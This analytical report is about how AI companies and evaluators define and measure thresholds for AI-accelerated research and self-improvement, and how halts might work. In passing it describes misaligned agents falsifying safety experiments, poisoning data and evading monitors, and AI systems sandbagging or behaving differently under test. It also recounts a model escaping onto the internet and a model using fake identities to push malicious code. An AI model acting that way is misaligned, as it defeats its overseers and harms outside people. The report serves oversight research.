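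Anthropic has since declared the threshold met. It made that determination in a prospectus amendment of 10 November, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models met the threshold.

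Twenty days after the amendment, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Crossing the threshold did not in itself require this pause. Pausing general release also does not stop development, and a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

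Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0 (September 2025), centers on critical capability levels, at which a model may pose "heightened risk of severe harm" unless the company takes precautions. Some of these levels concern machine learning research. For advanced levels of this kind, version 3.0 extended the precautions to large-scale use inside Google, according to the company's announcement as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. The extension matters because a model can speed up AI research without reaching a customer.

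Version 3.1 (April 2026) treats research automation and misalignment as one area of risk and adds lower "tracked" levels to some areas. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, before a model with a critical capability is generally released, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind also recommends especially strong protection against the theft of models that reach the research levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

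Because of these differences, one company's alarm can't easily serve as another's. If OpenAI and Anthropic both doubled their pace of progress, Anthropic might have to declare its threshold met while OpenAI was still well short of Critical. If both reached fivefold speed and sustained it, OpenAI's promise would require it to halt, while Anthropic might not have to.

### Two thresholds for two dangers

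Clymer and colleagues, who work at institutions in China and the West, drew up their proposal after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They separate two dangers that the company policies tend to treat as one. The first is that people may lose track of how a company builds and tests its models when AI does most of the research. The second is that safety measures and governments may fall behind when research becomes much faster.

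Their Threshold One concerns the loss of oversight. A company crosses it when doing without AI agents in its software research would cost more productivity than laying off half its engineers and researchers. A company with 1,000 such staff would have crossed it if it would rather lose 500 of them than its agents. By then, according to the proposal, developers should:

- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train, test and safeguard their AI systems, even where agents do the work
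- have robust tools to detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs

Misaligned agents could falsify safety experiments, plant bugs or slip harmful material into training data. They could also use chips meant for experiments to find ways around their monitors. The proposed tools must therefore work against agents that try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

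Threshold Two concerns speed. A company crosses it when AI agents could improve quickly, for example within a year, to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would need no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give, and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. By then, developers should:

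- rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally
- have enough security to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical AI software

That amount of compute is a generous allowance, although the paper describes it as "little". If a leading training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, agents could use almost 10²⁸ and still meet the definition.

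For Threshold One, developers would track how much code agents write on their own, whether agents can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how useful technical staff find them. For Threshold Two, they would add the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much AI helps employees, and the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous capabilities. The authors propose no specific metric for Threshold Two, because they doubt that anyone can specify in advance what evidence would show whether an acceleration will last.

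The proposal describes both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and its recommendations are preparations to complete before a company crosses them. As an alarm, it has two weaknesses: it doesn't require anyone to stop at either threshold, and it lacks a measurable indicator for the more dangerous one. Its useful contribution is to separate the two dangers, since a company could lose oversight of its research even if that research doesn't speed up.

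### How late OpenAI's alarm would sound

The May 2026 LessWrong post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold would let about three years of progress accumulate before it triggered a halt. The estimate assumes that the threshold's "several months" means six, and that research speeds up from the 2024 pace to five times that pace and then stays there.

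Six months at fivefold speed gives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 years of progress at the 2024 pace. The other half-year has to come from the period when research is speeding up, but the post does not give the calculation or the length of that period. If the speed rises steadily from one to five times the 2024 pace, it averages three times that pace, so a two-month rise would supply the missing half-year and a longer rise would supply more.

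| Time taken to rise from 1× to 5× | Progress during the rise | Progress in six months at 5× | Total, in years at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a sudden jump) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two months | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Six months | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| One year | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Three years is therefore a low estimate unless the acceleration is very sudden. The estimate would be too high if OpenAI took "several months" to mean three, since three months at full speed would contribute only 1.25 years. The critic also expects the pace to keep rising past fivefold, which would increase every total in the table.

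Anthropic's illustrative figures assume that compute and efficiency together improve ninefold in a normal year. Six months at that pace would bring a threefold gain, while six months at five times that pace would bring a 243-fold gain (9^2.5). OpenAI's example implies a new generation every four weeks, so six or seven generations would arrive while the company waited to see whether the pace would last.

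OpenAI could act earlier under its own framework. A superhuman research agent would count as Critical without any waiting period, though the critic dismisses this indicator as also too late. OpenAI also calls for extra safeguards during the development of models it forecasts will reach Critical. But it promises to halt only when a model reaches Critical, so the critic's main point still holds.

The critic also argues that the threshold can't be measured, because OpenAI never defines a generational improvement. OpenAI's own example is the step from o1 to o3. Of the two capability indices discussed above, Epoch AI's public index puts that step at 4.5 points and Anthropic's version puts it at 6.5. Anyone checking whether later models had improved as much would first have to choose an index.

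The post is less convincing when it suggests that measurement error might hide a fivefold acceleration. It cites an estimate of algorithmic progress with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, so a fivefold change would still stand out if researchers had enough data. A few months of data would be much noisier, but the same noise would hide a twofold change more easily. The post contrasts Anthropic's twofold threshold with OpenAI's, but a lower threshold gives earlier warning partly by allowing more false alarms.

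The critic calls another part of the framework an "escape hatch". If a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are real limits, but OpenAI judges the overall risk itself. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so a lower standard could also end it sooner.

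The critic's main demand is that independent bodies decide whether a company has crossed a threshold. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber capabilities, but nobody outside OpenAI tested self-improvement. Independent decisions matter because it can be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. After an OpenAI model escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company, experts disagreed about whether it had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if the incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

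OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in a model that followed GPT-5.6 Sol. This standard requires the company to show that a model is below the threshold. Applying the same rule to self-improvement would trigger the alarm earlier, perhaps much earlier. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its own research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A scheme for several companies would have to state which side bears the burden of proof, because the same evidence could lead to a halt under one rule but not the other.

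### A halt at a two-month time horizon

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes replacing that red line with a halt when a model's time horizon, as defined by METR, passes two months. An independent body would do the evaluation. The threshold is based on the paper's estimate that a good researcher without AI needs about two months to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. A model that passed it would complete tasks that take a person that long half the time.

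This proposal has clear advantages over OpenAI's wording. It uses one number on an existing scale, and an outside organisation measures it. People can also estimate in advance when AI will reach the threshold. Assuming that the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, the critic expects the world to have roughly two years to prepare.

Even so, "two months" needs a definition. Two years contain about 6.9 such doublings, a 116-fold increase. If two months means 336 working hours (42 days of eight hours), the forecast implies a starting point of about three hours. If it means all 1,460 hours, day and night, the starting point is between 12 and 13 hours. At the assumed rate, the choice between these definitions shifts the date of the halt by more than seven months.

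It is also hard to measure how long the tasks take people. To establish that a task takes a skilled person two months, testers have to pay skilled people to spend two months on it, preferably several people on each of many tasks. By the time they finish, the time horizon may have grown by another 50%, at the rate the critic assumes. If they extrapolate from shorter tasks instead, the halt will depend on a disputed forecast.

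A more basic objection is that the danger comes from how fast AI research is moving, which the time horizon of a single model doesn't measure. A model might pass the two-month threshold without speeding up research much, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Research might also accelerate before any model reaches the threshold, if a company ran thousands of agents on tasks of a few days each and people combined the results. So the threshold is better suited to starting an outside investigation than to ordering a halt by itself.

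The critic concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary and cares more about having a concrete commitment. A commenter under the post would rather stop development immediately, arguing that each new model makes a pause harder. The reply was that an immediate pause would be ideal, but a future threshold is more politically acceptable. That may be true, but a company's willingness to agree to a distant threshold is weak evidence that it will stop on reaching it.

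### Where assistance ends

AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, and people have long used software to design better computers. A rule against AI "helping to build AI" would therefore prohibit ordinary work, but a rule that applies only once no person is involved could miss most of the acceleration in AI progress.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor place to draw the line, because coding is only part of research. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how the remaining work limits the overall speed. If AI does a fraction f of the original work s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

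1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s).

If coding takes 40 percent of the time needed to develop a model and AI does it ten times faster, the whole process becomes only about 1.6 times faster. Even if AI worked instantly, it would have to take over at least half of the original work to double the speed and at least 80 percent to increase it fivefold. These figures are correct only if the steps happen one after another and stay the same. In practice, AI may also choose better experiments and make some steps unnecessary, so the speed-up could be larger.

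Measuring the speed of progress avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose AI research gets harder, so that people working without AI would make half as much progress as last year, but AI doubles what they achieve. Measured progress stays the same. Under its July revision, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. That is reasonable for an alarm about runaway acceleration, but the company would depend on AI for half its progress, and its staff might no longer understand much of the work. Clymer and colleagues' comparison with layoffs would probably detect that dependence.

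Another possibility is to draw the line at human approval, as the scientists who met in Beijing did. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A manager who approves a thousand AI-designed experiments a day may satisfy the wording of the rule without understanding any of them. Anthropic now proposes publishing measures of how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates its compute. A regulator could use the oversight measures to test whether the approval is meaningful.

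A workable definition would treat self-improvement as a matter of degree, so that nobody has to decide when assistance becomes self-improvement. It would set separate thresholds for dependence and speed. The dependence test measures how much a company's research would suffer if it switched its AI off, and a high result should bring stricter monitoring and outside inspection. The speed test measures how much progress is accelerating because of AI, and a high result is a reason to slow down or stop.

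### Whether AI systems would resist improvement

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib disputes the usual assumption that an AI system able to improve itself would do so. He argues that a more capable successor might have different goals, so creating it would endanger the original system for much the same reasons that advanced AI endangers people. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would behave.

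Giving the successor the same training objective would not solve the problem. Salib imagines a system trained to make paper clips that has learned to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards. It trains a successor on the same objective, but the successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but the original system has lost what it valued and gained a stronger rival for the metal.

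Whether a system would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning its successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest, because most people can follow the argument, while only a few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. A system would therefore most likely recognise the danger before it could improve itself, and then wait until it had solved alignment. He predicts a plateau at roughly human-level ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". He adds that a few such systems might coordinate better than people do, for example by showing one another their code.

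The main reply is that the systems may have no say, because people can order the improvement. A company can direct its models to write code and run experiments, then train the next model itself. Salib concedes that people could push AI past human level directly, including by running millions of human-level systems together. He also excludes narrow tools that are unaware of their own goals, although he calls their use in improving AI a serious danger. His argument therefore concerns AI systems that improve themselves on their own initiative, while the company thresholds mostly concern research that people have chosen to automate. Anthropic described such research when it said, in a statement Zinner quotes, that its use of AI "has already been accelerating" its work.

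If Salib is right about the systems' motives, the alarm could become harder to read. He suggests AI systems might corrupt researchers' data or plant bugs to stop people from building more capable AI. A system with that motive would also have reason to do badly on tests of AI research ability, so a company could underestimate how close the system was to the threshold.

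## Measuring whether a threshold has been crossed

By December 2026, companies and outside evaluators had published many measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, with results ranging from no significant change to a 52-fold increase. In the spring, METR (2026) surveyed people about how AI tools affect their work. In June, Anthropic released figures about its own staff and code in *When AI builds itself*. Google DeepMind reported on its own progress in October. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed OpenAI's pretraining loss.

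| Source | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Anthropic | Speed-up Claude achieved on a small training program, April 2026 | About 52 times |
| Anthropic | Researchers' estimates of their output with AI compared with none, March 2026 | About 4 times |
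| METR's survey | Respondents' estimates of how much more valuable AI tools make their work | 1.4 to 2 times |
| METR's assessment | Pace of improvement on Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Google DeepMind | Pace of improvement on its internal capability index | No significant change |
| Cotra, Denain and Cunningham | Rate at which OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen since February 2026 | 7.1 times |

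An alarm for self-improvement needs to measure the overall pace of progress and how much of any increase in that pace is due to AI. Only Google DeepMind's report and METR's assessment of Anthropic address both.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave them scores for unreleased models and the date most employees could start using each one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that those dates put the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones. METR worked from records and did not ask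 to test the unreleased models itself.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

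After also considering the unpublished evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Anthropic's own policy also puts the threshold at roughly a doubling, which falls inside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index alone is therefore not enough for an evaluator to prove that the company has crossed the threshold, or for the company to rule that out.

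METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current increase, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would therefore be multiplying Anthropic's progress by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2).

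The main challenge to this explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous critic on LessWrong. It attributes the 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's index almost entirely to OpenAI, which was then introducing reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have been later in applying reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale. This would fit METR's lower figure for all developers, since OpenAI's earlier speed-up would already be in the baseline.

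Other critics question the size or shape of the change. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

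Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Adding the unreleased internal models rules that out and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It doesn't establish the cause, though, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

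### What the redactions hid

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached different conclusions from the same data.

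Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason not to publish it, but a regulator with a duty of confidentiality could see the same evidence without passing it on to competitors.

Redaction also affected how the company's own August estimate appeared to the public. Anthropic's public risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described an overall speed-up above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, but a reader of the public version would have thought the company was still below its threshold.

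In September, Anthropic proposed three measurements that companies could publish regularly: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. It published a snapshot of its own figures and said it expected them to shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

None of the three measures shows how fast research is moving. The first comes closest, but AI could take over much of the research without making it any faster, for example by running the same experiments people used to run. The third would help outsiders check a promise to move compute from capabilities to safety. METR had planned to examine how compute was split between the two during its assessment, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

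### From faster coding to faster progress

Most of the figures in *When AI builds itself* describe individual steps in research. For the 52-fold speed-up, Anthropic gave Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asked it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 had achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The result is good evidence that Claude has become better at optimising code. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code could be improved, and that it does not represent a speed-up in real training.

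The eightfold increase in code is closer to everyday work, though Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer the effect on research. If a researcher used to split their time evenly between coding and other work, and each project needs the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the number of projects they finish and the amount of code they write. An eightfold increase therefore means people now use more code per hour of other work. Kwa concludes that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

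Others at METR disagree. One objection in the comments on Kwa's post is that making code easier to write may let a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. *When AI builds itself* also includes an example of work that adds less than its size suggests. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic counts this as work that would not have happened without AI, so it did not save the company four years in developing its next model.

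Surveys have a similar problem. Respondents to METR's survey reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 research staff, and the company expects that the true effect was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if the speed-up were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be equally happy to trade all its AI assistance for each technical employee being able to do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. The author considered this very unlikely.

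In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample, framing and coarse answer options of a similar staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. Tom's Hardware notes that the June figures are unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. A company may benefit from reporting that its AI is very productive when it is selling shares, and from reporting the opposite when it is close to a safety threshold.

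By October, Anthropic staff were reporting in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a figure this large is nevertheless consistent with a doubling of overall progress.

In the illustrative year used earlier, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the pace of progress raises that to 81-fold. If compute still triples, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 27-fold to make up the rest, and since 27 = 3³, algorithmic progress has to run three times as fast.

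Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour (L) and experimental compute (K) matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × K). If K does not change, Cotra's two- to threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much.

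The calculation explains how staff can feel ten times faster while the company moves only twice as fast. It is weak evidence for either number, because it depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with compute. Tripling the rate of discovery would take about five times as much labour if the rate were proportional to L^0.7, and almost forty times as much if it were proportional to L^0.3.

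### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's October report seems to contradict METR's result most clearly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

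Both results may be correct, since the two companies may use AI differently or have different bottlenecks. An index could also stay steady despite a large contribution from AI if research has become harder. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). To tell whether that conflicts with the October report, an outsider would need an estimate of how fast Google would have progressed without AI.

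The sevenfold figure for OpenAI comes from 13 models tested on the same held-out text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

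AI assistance is only one possible cause. A more ordinary explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model released around the time of the break in similar terms. If gw is right, loss should decline more slowly again once the company has used up the backlog. The next few models will therefore be better evidence than the present trend.

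METR has also suggested why loss accelerated when the capability indices did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers think models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. How much a model gains from writing out more reasoning affects its index score but not its pretraining loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

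### Judgement is harder to test

METR's capability update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, tests publicly available models on skills relevant to AI research. METR's older tasks had become too short for the best models. METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what those tasks could measure, so the update adds tasks that would take people much longer, and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

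In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

Anthropic has tried to measure models' judgement using real research sessions. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were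 judged better only about 20 percent of the time.

METR's twofold estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and it is unclear how far it extends to work like this. Weak judgement might limit self-improvement, because somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental, and that people can supervise far more work if they only have to set the direction. If so, research could speed up a great deal while AI still did badly on tests of judgement, so low scores are not a good reason to conclude that a company is below its threshold.

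### How a reading can fail

Once every new model scores near the maximum on a test, evaluators can't use it to tell how much better the latest one is. On CORE-Bench, which checks whether a model can reproduce the results of published research, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had effectively mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported in August that its most concrete tests had begun to reach this point, which made the company less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

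Controlled trials can also struggle to recruit participants. METR had been measuring how much AI speeds up software developers by comparing their work with and without it. METR (2026) found that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR could no longer reliably measure how long each task took.

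Testers may also put too little effort into drawing out what a model can do. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is the work testers put into the prompts, tools and supporting software. A company that uses its own model every day, with specialised tools and plenty of compute, may get much more out of it than an evaluator with a few weeks and a modest budget.

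A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The danger for an alarm is that the model does worse on a test of research ability than in real work. Evaluators can look for this by comparing test results with the model's ordinary work inside the company, but they need access to internal records to do so. If the company redacts the comparison, other experts can't check it.

These failures mostly make AI look less capable or less useful than it is, except for redaction, which can hide an error in either direction. Staff surveys tend to overstate AI's capability or usefulness. Averaging the two kinds of evidence would not remove the errors, because nobody knows how large each one is. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had warned that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that if-then commitments give them.

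### How much to trust an alarm

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when real crossings are rare. Suppose a company crosses a threshold in 5 percent of quarters, and a test catches 80 percent of these crossings but also sounds an alarm in 10 percent of the other quarters. In 1,000 quarters, the test would catch 40 of the 50 crossings and sound 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, would be real.

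A second test with the same accuracy can confirm the first. If the tests err independently and the alarm sounds only when both are positive, it catches 64 percent of crossings (0.8²) and sounds falsely in 1 percent of the other quarters (0.1²). That gives 32 real alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about 77 percent of the alarms are real. However, requiring two positive tests means missing 18 of the 50 crossings instead of 10.

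| Rule | Crossings caught | False alarms per 1,000 quarters | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 95 | 30% |
| Both tests positive | 64% | 9.5 | 77% |
| Either test positive | 96% | 180.5 | 21% |

The right rule depends on what follows the alarm. If it only starts an investigation, a false alarm does little harm, and either test alone should be enough. If it stops development, regulators may want to require both. But waiting for a second test is dangerous when AI is improving quickly.

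Independence is hard to achieve. Two evaluators who use the same benchmarks, or rely on the same company's data, are likely to make the same mistakes. If the second test always agrees with the first, the share of alarms that are real stays at 30 percent. A better pair of tests would measure different things, such as how fast a capability index grows and how much less a research team produces without AI.

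The result also depends on the assumed starting probability of 5 percent. If other evidence already suggested an even chance of a crossing, a positive result from a single test would raise the probability to about 89 percent. That starting point is closer to Anthropic's position in late 2026, when the company had said it was near or past its threshold.

### Who takes the reading

A company has the most complete data on its own models and can measure them before anyone outside knows they exist. It also decides which figures to publish, and the August risk report shows how much that choice can matter.

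Outside evaluators can reduce this problem if they work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

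In mid-November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. A delay could defeat the purpose of an alarm if the company keeps using the model for research in the meantime, so an alarm scheme should let evaluators report immediately that a threshold has been crossed and publish the details later.

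Embedded evaluators still depend on the company's cooperation. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work, but companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. During the assessment, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Since METR works inside both companies, its errors could affect the readings for both.

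Evaluators' access also varies between exercises. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The later assessment at Anthropic included more detailed data about research but no testing of unreleased models. Evaluators need both the data and access to the models for a reliable reading, because test scores alone don't show how much a model speeds up research, and evaluators can't check those scores from records alone.

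A government institute could have legal powers that private evaluators lack. It could demand evidence, keep it confidential and apply the same test to every company in its country. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, a step that could give legislators the full METR report without making it public.

Existing government arrangements fall short of this. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's article on the licensing of AI models, *The Many Open Questions...* (October 2026). An alarm for self-improvement can't be tied to a release date, because a model can accelerate research as soon as the company's own staff start using it. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release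 Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose how the framework worked.

Government testers can also make mistakes. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but the model had reached people outside the test.

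The most credible arrangement for a threshold that several companies share would combine these sources. The company would supply the data, embedded evaluators would do the measurement, and an institute with legal powers would see the unredacted evidence. The institute should also commission some tests from a group that has no access agreement with the company, since that group would have less to lose by reporting that the threshold had been crossed.

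## Deciding what stops, who decides and when work resumes

People who design an alarm have to choose in advance which activities stop when an evaluator confirms that a company has crossed a threshold, whether competitors stop too, whether the halt begins automatically or waits for a decision, and what would end it.

### What a halt can cover

| What stops | What can continue | Danger it suits best |
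|---|---|---|
| Release to customers | Internal use, training and research | Misuse by customers |
| Use inside the company | Training, and research without the model | Self-improvement and loss of oversight |
| Training of more capable models | Use of existing models, and research on better methods | Capabilities that no model has yet |
| Research on capabilities | Safety research and sales of existing models | Better algorithms that make later training cheaper |

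A halt on release is the easiest to check, because customers notice at once. It does little to prevent recursive self-improvement, since the company's own researchers can keep using the model, as they could after Anthropic paused general releases in November. A halt on internal use covers those researchers too, but outsiders need access to company records to know whether staff are obeying it.

If a pause covers only training, researchers can keep finding better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year. At that rate, a company that stopped training for a year could resume on the same chips with six times the effective compute of its last run. Halting capabilities research as well would prevent much of this gain, but regulators would then have to separate that research from safety work, which often involves the same experiments and staff.

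A halt at one company deals with the danger from its own model, but competitors are usually not far behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If a competitor that far behind progressed at four times the ordinary speed, it would catch up with a leader that had halted in under two months (7 ÷ 4 = 1.75). The leader could use that time to improve its safeguards, but a longer halt would achieve little unless the competitor stopped too.

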